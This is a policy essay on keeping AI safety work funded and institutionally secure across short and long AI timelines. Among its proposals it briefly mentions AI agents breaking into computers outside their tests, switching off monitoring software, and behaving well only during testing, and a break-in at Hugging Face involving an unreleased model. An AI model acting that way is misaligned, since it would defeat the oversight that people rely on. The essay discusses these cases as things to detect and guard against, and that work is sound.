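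According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers can probably do the most good if AI comes early, because they can start immediately. Donors probably have more leverage if it comes later, because new organizations take time to absorb money. The note is rough by its own description, and its percentages rest on guesses, such as how much influence China will have in 2045, so the distinction between people and money is more useful than the percentages.

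The argument for switching later holds for most research, but not for things that take time to build, such as measurement records and relationships. Scientists in 1980 could not go back and measure the carbon dioxide of 1960, and American physicists got to know Evgeny Velikhov before they knew he advised Gorbachev. If AI safety researchers need a 20-year record in 2046, someone has to start it in 2026, even though it looks least urgent then.

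### Three kinds of delay

In a technical stall, AI stops improving much despite the companies' efforts. Investors lose money, some developers close, and people who warned about AI look foolish. Constantin (2015), in *AI timelines and strategies*, counted roughly 15 years between past AI booms and noted that innovative companies usually stay at their peak for only about a decade. Influence inside today's leading companies might therefore be worth little by the next boom. She also thought strong AI in the 2020s very unlikely, which now looks mistaken, but her advice was meant for a long delay, however likely that is.

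An agreed slowdown would probably bring money to AI safety at first, because governments would need people to test models and check that others were keeping the agreement. Later, a working agreement would put that funding at risk by inviting the argument that a critic of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) made in 1995, that existing treaties left the agency too little to negotiate.

Public interest could also fade while AI companies remain rich. In a November 2026 exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Some of those voters were probably thinking of electricity bills, and concern about the environment has usually fallen when jobs were scarce. Public money would be most at risk in this kind of delay.

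### A public goal that does not wear out

The 1 km asteroid goal worked because the number of large asteroids was roughly fixed and outsiders could check how many NASA had found. AI tests go out of date too fast to support a similar goal. METR's time horizon measures the longest tasks an AI can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. By May 2026, METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. When the hardest tier of the FrontierMath test came out in July 2025, the best AI scored about 5 percent. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, had declared that tier saturated. Both tests also measure what AI can do, so a higher score is not progress on safety.

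A legislature could instead set a coverage goal, such as independently testing 90 percent of the most capable new models and publishing the results. DSIT, the department responsible for the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, but calculating what share that is would require an agreed list of which models count.

The goal could fail if its list leaves out dangerous systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a pending House bill, covers systems costing more than $100 million in computing to train and earning at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). If computing costs halved every three years, a model that costs $160 million to train today would cost $40 million in six years and drop off a list using that cost threshold without becoming any safer. A goal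 that counted only released models would also have missed the model involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI had not released.

Counting tests also encourages cheap ones. The UK institute warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). The goal would need a minimum standard for each test, and somebody would have to keep raising it. Coverage is still a better goal than a benchmark score because it gives supporters something to report. Second Thoughts points out that success in AI safety often means another year without a disaster, and recommends looking for early wins, even small ones, that build support.

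### A host with its own reasons to pay

The armed forces paid for early climate science because they needed to understand the air and the sea anyway. Similarly, governments that use AI agents need nearly the same tools that researchers who worry about AI escaping human control want. The AI INSIGHT Act, a House Republican bill, would help federal agencies find the AI agents on their networks, restrict what those agents can reach, monitor them and turn them off when needed, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

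Agencies could fund safety research through procurement by requiring yearly tests of whether the AI agents they buy stay within their permissions. This funding would hold up well if technical progress stalled, because the agents already in use would still need testing. It should also continue if the public lost interest, since officials who depend on the agents would have a reason to keep paying for the tests.

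The British government's autumn budget suggests that it is easier to make the case for security than for preventing distant catastrophe. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised to "keep UK safe from threats". The package included an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and money for cyber defense and a biosecurity laboratory, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies shut down websites because AI had found serious flaws in a common programming language. Officials must have planned most of the package earlier, so the shutdowns are unlikely to explain it.

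The weakness is that a host pays for answers to its own questions, as Naomi Oreskes found in oceanography. An agency that buys AI agents wants to know whether they leak files, but has less reason to ask whether a much more capable system might behave well only during testing. The host can also change the work's purpose. When the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute, the Department of Commerce said the institute would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" and serve as industry's main contact in the government for testing.

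### A long record with two keepers

The Keeling curve became valuable because one group measured the same gas in the same way for decades and another group checked it. AI models change every few months, so a similar record for AI would have to keep the test constant. Two organizations could give the same unpublished tasks to every major model. To catch drift in their own methods, they could also retest some old models each year, much as Keeling compared his reference gases. Developers retire old models, so both organizations would need a lasting right to run them.

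They would also have to control how much computing each test uses. Suppose a model solves 30 percent of the tasks with $1,000 of computing and 50 percent with $10,000. If the testers spent $1,000 in the first year and $10,000 in the second, the recorded score would rise 20 points although the model had not changed. They could avoid this by running two tests each year, one at a fixed budget and one at whatever budget is normal that year.

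A record of incidents would be simpler to keep, because an accident still counts as one after the technology changes. Congress has several proposals. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June the House science committee approved a voluntary program to track AI flaws. The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. But that bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the Hugging Face break-in, which began in such a test.

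Another House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would set up a board to find the causes of major cyber and AI incidents. The board would have no power to regulate, and its findings would not make anyone liable, which should make companies more willing to talk. But a majority of the board would have to vote to open each investigation, so the list of cases would depend on who the members were. Such a list is acceptable for learning from incidents but is a poor measure of whether they are becoming more common. A better measure would count every report that meets a fixed definition and also track how much people use AI, though the count would still rise whenever reporting improved.

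The two keepers should have different sources of funding. A government laboratory and a university with its own endowment would protect the record better than two nonprofits with the same main donor. The most likely failure is that one of the keepers loses a grant at a routine renewal.

### Rules for raising an alarm

Asteroid warnings work because observers share their data, two groups can calculate within hours how likely an impact is, and everyone agreed on the warning thresholds beforehand. Nobody can calculate the chance of a catastrophe from an AI test, so AI alarms would have to be triggered by observable events, such as an agent breaking into a computer outside its test or switching off the software that monitors it. The developer would report the event by a fixed deadline, and a second group with access to the same model and logs would try to reproduce it. Both would then publish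 what they saw and which innocent explanations they couldn't rule out.

A failure to reproduce the event would be much weaker evidence than a failed search for an asteroid on its collision course, because AI systems behave differently from one run to the next. If an agent does something dangerous in 1 run out of 100, a second group that tries 50 runs has about a 60 percent chance of seeing nothing. With 300 runs, that chance falls to about 5 percent. The rules should therefore state how many runs a check requires. Otherwise, a company could dismiss a real warning after a brief test.

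The government does not yet have the right to make such checks. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a June 2026 executive order that asks agencies to arrange voluntary access to new models for up to 30 days, and a bill that would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine certain models before release. The agency has the necessary security clearances, but it might keep its results secret, as the military did with its fireball data. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, with more than two dozen members, plans to respond quickly to incidents by drawing on members' contacts in industry and intelligence. Those contacts could help information move faster, but they could not replace a second measurement.

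Forecasts need rules too, because the AI field's most likely false alarm is a predicted date that passes without the predicted event. *AI 2027* was meant as an illustration, but Ord expects some people to dismiss the field's warnings if the scenario's events don't happen on time. He suggests giving a range. Kokotajlo's median at the time was four years away, but he also saw a 10 percent chance of arrival within a year and a 10 percent chance that it would take more than 25. A policymaker who hears all three numbers is less likely to feel misled if it hasn't happened by year five.

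### A home in law and a line in the budget

Planetary defense gained most from having its own budget line, which let NASA pay for a telescope that kept losing scientific contests. The main public bodies for AI safety have less secure arrangements:

| Body | Money | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| US center | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | No statute of its own; a bill is pending |
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year, plus the £120 million announced in October 2026 | Part of a government department; no statute of its own |
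| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | Duties under the EU's AI Act of 2024 |

The American center has had three names since the Biden administration created it in 2023, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the center has had only an acting director since, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing its test results.

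Officials at the center have also begun reporting informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes plans to move three senior officials there and reports a White House official's explanation that coordinating with the Commerce Department had been difficult. Some people think this could bring the center more attention and money. Closeness to the White House is not a problem in itself, since John F. Kennedy also wanted ACDA's director to have access to the president. But the center, unlike ACDA, has no statute or duty to report to Congress, and it now says little publicly.

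The center's budget is also weak. The instructions accompanying the 2026 spending law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and "up to" $10 million of that for the center. Because the $10 million is a ceiling, officials could spend less on the center without ignoring Congress. In a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, House members asked the appropriations committees to make the parent agency's AI work a priority for 2027.

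In June the House science committee voted unanimously to put the center into law, under a fourth name. The bill, by California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. He said that was too little and proposed raising it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that by late November House Republicans hoped to pass a version authorizing $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 before Democrats take over on January 3. Appropriators would still decide whether to provide the money, as they did with George Brown's asteroid bills.

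The UK's AI Security Institute is much stronger. It says it has more than 100 technical staff, access to leading models before release, and long-term funding commitments. But ministers can easily reorganize such bodies. According to DSIT's annual report for 2025 to 2026, one of its agencies, Building Digital UK, had become a directorate inside the department, and the UK Space Agency was about to become one too. The institute also depends on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models, which may be why *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

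The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the three because the AI Act gives the Commission duties and powers over developers of general-purpose models, including the power to fine them from August 2026. But the Office is part of the Commission and could lose influence there to officials who want to promote European industry, as arms control officials in the State Department lost influence to regional diplomats.

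A good statute would give the testing body its own budget line, a director with a fixed term, and a duty to publish results by a deadline unless doing so would help attackers. The duty to publish matters most, because outsiders can see when somebody breaks it. A later Congress could still trade the statute away, as happened with ACDA's, or officials could hold back the money, as they did with the grants to the Mauna Loa scientists. The statute could also fix the wrong mission in law for decades, so it should describe the body's tasks in general terms and leave the choice of tests to its staff.

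### Contacts between rivals

Pugwash was useful because scientists from rival states had met for years before a government needed them. AI has the start of such a network. Senior Chinese and Western scientists have met unofficially since 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. After a 2023 summit in Britain, governments also backed an International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and, like the IPCC's reports, reviews existing research.

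These contacts would become more valuable in a long delay. According to Forethought's note, China is about as likely as the United States to lead in AI by 2045, and a strong safety community there would take a long time to build. Funders could support a small permanent staff for ten years, along with regular meetings that include people in their thirties, so that one generation doesn't lead the field for decades, as happened in the nuclear field. This would cost much less than thoroughly testing a single advanced model.

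American suspicion of China could make such meetings hard to sustain. Lau and colleagues describe how a scandal over alleged Chinese spying at Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, led to a bipartisan push in November for tighter controls on chip exports. An American researcher who meets Chinese colleagues regularly could face the kind of accusation a Senate subcommittee made against Pugwash in 1961. Publishing the names of participants and funders while keeping the discussions private would help. A cut at the UK institute could also damage the assessment report, because the report's support staff work there.

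### Who pays, and what a stall would do

AI developers, a few large donors and governments pay for most AI safety work. The best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. When the MacArthur Foundation left nuclear policy, that field lost about a third of its foundation money. AI safety could suffer at least as much if one donor stopped funding it.

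The more unusual danger is that AI safety's funding depends on the success of AI itself. According to Forethought's note, investments in AI companies have made the safety community fairly rich, and an AI winter could cause the value of those companies to crash. Suppose a donor holds $1 billion in AI shares and gives away 5 percent a year, or $50 million. If a stall cuts the share price by 80 percent, the same rate yields $10 million. Developers would cut their safety teams at the same time, and politicians would lose interest. AI safety could therefore lose several funders at once, whereas Keeling's several funders protected him because they did not usually fail together.

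If the donor had sold half the shares first and kept the cash, a crash would leave $600 million and $30 million a year. The donor would miss some profit if the shares kept rising. But according to the note, the community would have more money than it can usefully spend if AI arrives very soon. The donor would therefore make large profits when money is least useful and take large losses when it is most needed. This is a strong reason to sell some shares early, although the note also describes investing in today's leading AI companies as most valuable if AI comes soon.

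Public bodies depend on the industry too. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for the UK's biosecurity work. The government is spending £100 million on the new laboratory and £65 million on related programs, so the credits could exceed the public money. Credits cost a company less than their face value and are worth nothing if it closes. Governments are a steadier source in a stall, but even the UK institute, which Mint's *AI oversight* calls the best-funded of its kind, gets £66 million a year, a small sum for a large country.

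### The cost if AI arrives soon

Several of these steps would be useful even if there is no delay:

| Step | If transformative AI arrives by 2030 | If it arrives after 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of most leading models | Useful at once | Useful if somebody keeps the list and tests current |
| Agreed rules for confirming alarms | Useful at once | Useful if people rehearse them |
| Security tests of AI that governments buy | Useful at once | Likely to keep its funding |
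| Incident record with two keepers | Some use within a year or two | Very valuable, and impossible to create later |
| Statute and budget line for a testing body | Useful only if Congress acts quickly | Very valuable |
| Meetings between American and Chinese scientists | Some use, mostly through existing contacts | Very valuable |
| Textbooks, student programs and endowments | Little use | Very valuable |

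The case for the first three rows does not depend on a delay, so disagreement over dates is no reason to put them off. An incident record costs little and cannot be started retroactively, so it is worth having even for someone who thinks a long delay is only 10 percent likely. Textbooks and endowments are much harder to justify to anyone who accepts the November forecasts. Constantin favored textbooks so that students in 2050 would know about today's concerns, which makes sense if transformative AI is still decades away then, but not if it arrives in 2028.

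If the field spent 15 percent of its money on the last three rows and transformative AI arrived in 2028, it would have wasted most of that 15 percent. The loss might be smaller, because spending that money on urgent work instead would have done little good in so short a time. Skilled people are scarcer than money, and a campaign for a new statute could take months from the few experts who are trying to make next year's models safe. The slower work should go mainly to people who could not do those experts' work, such as lawyers, archivists, retired officials and students.
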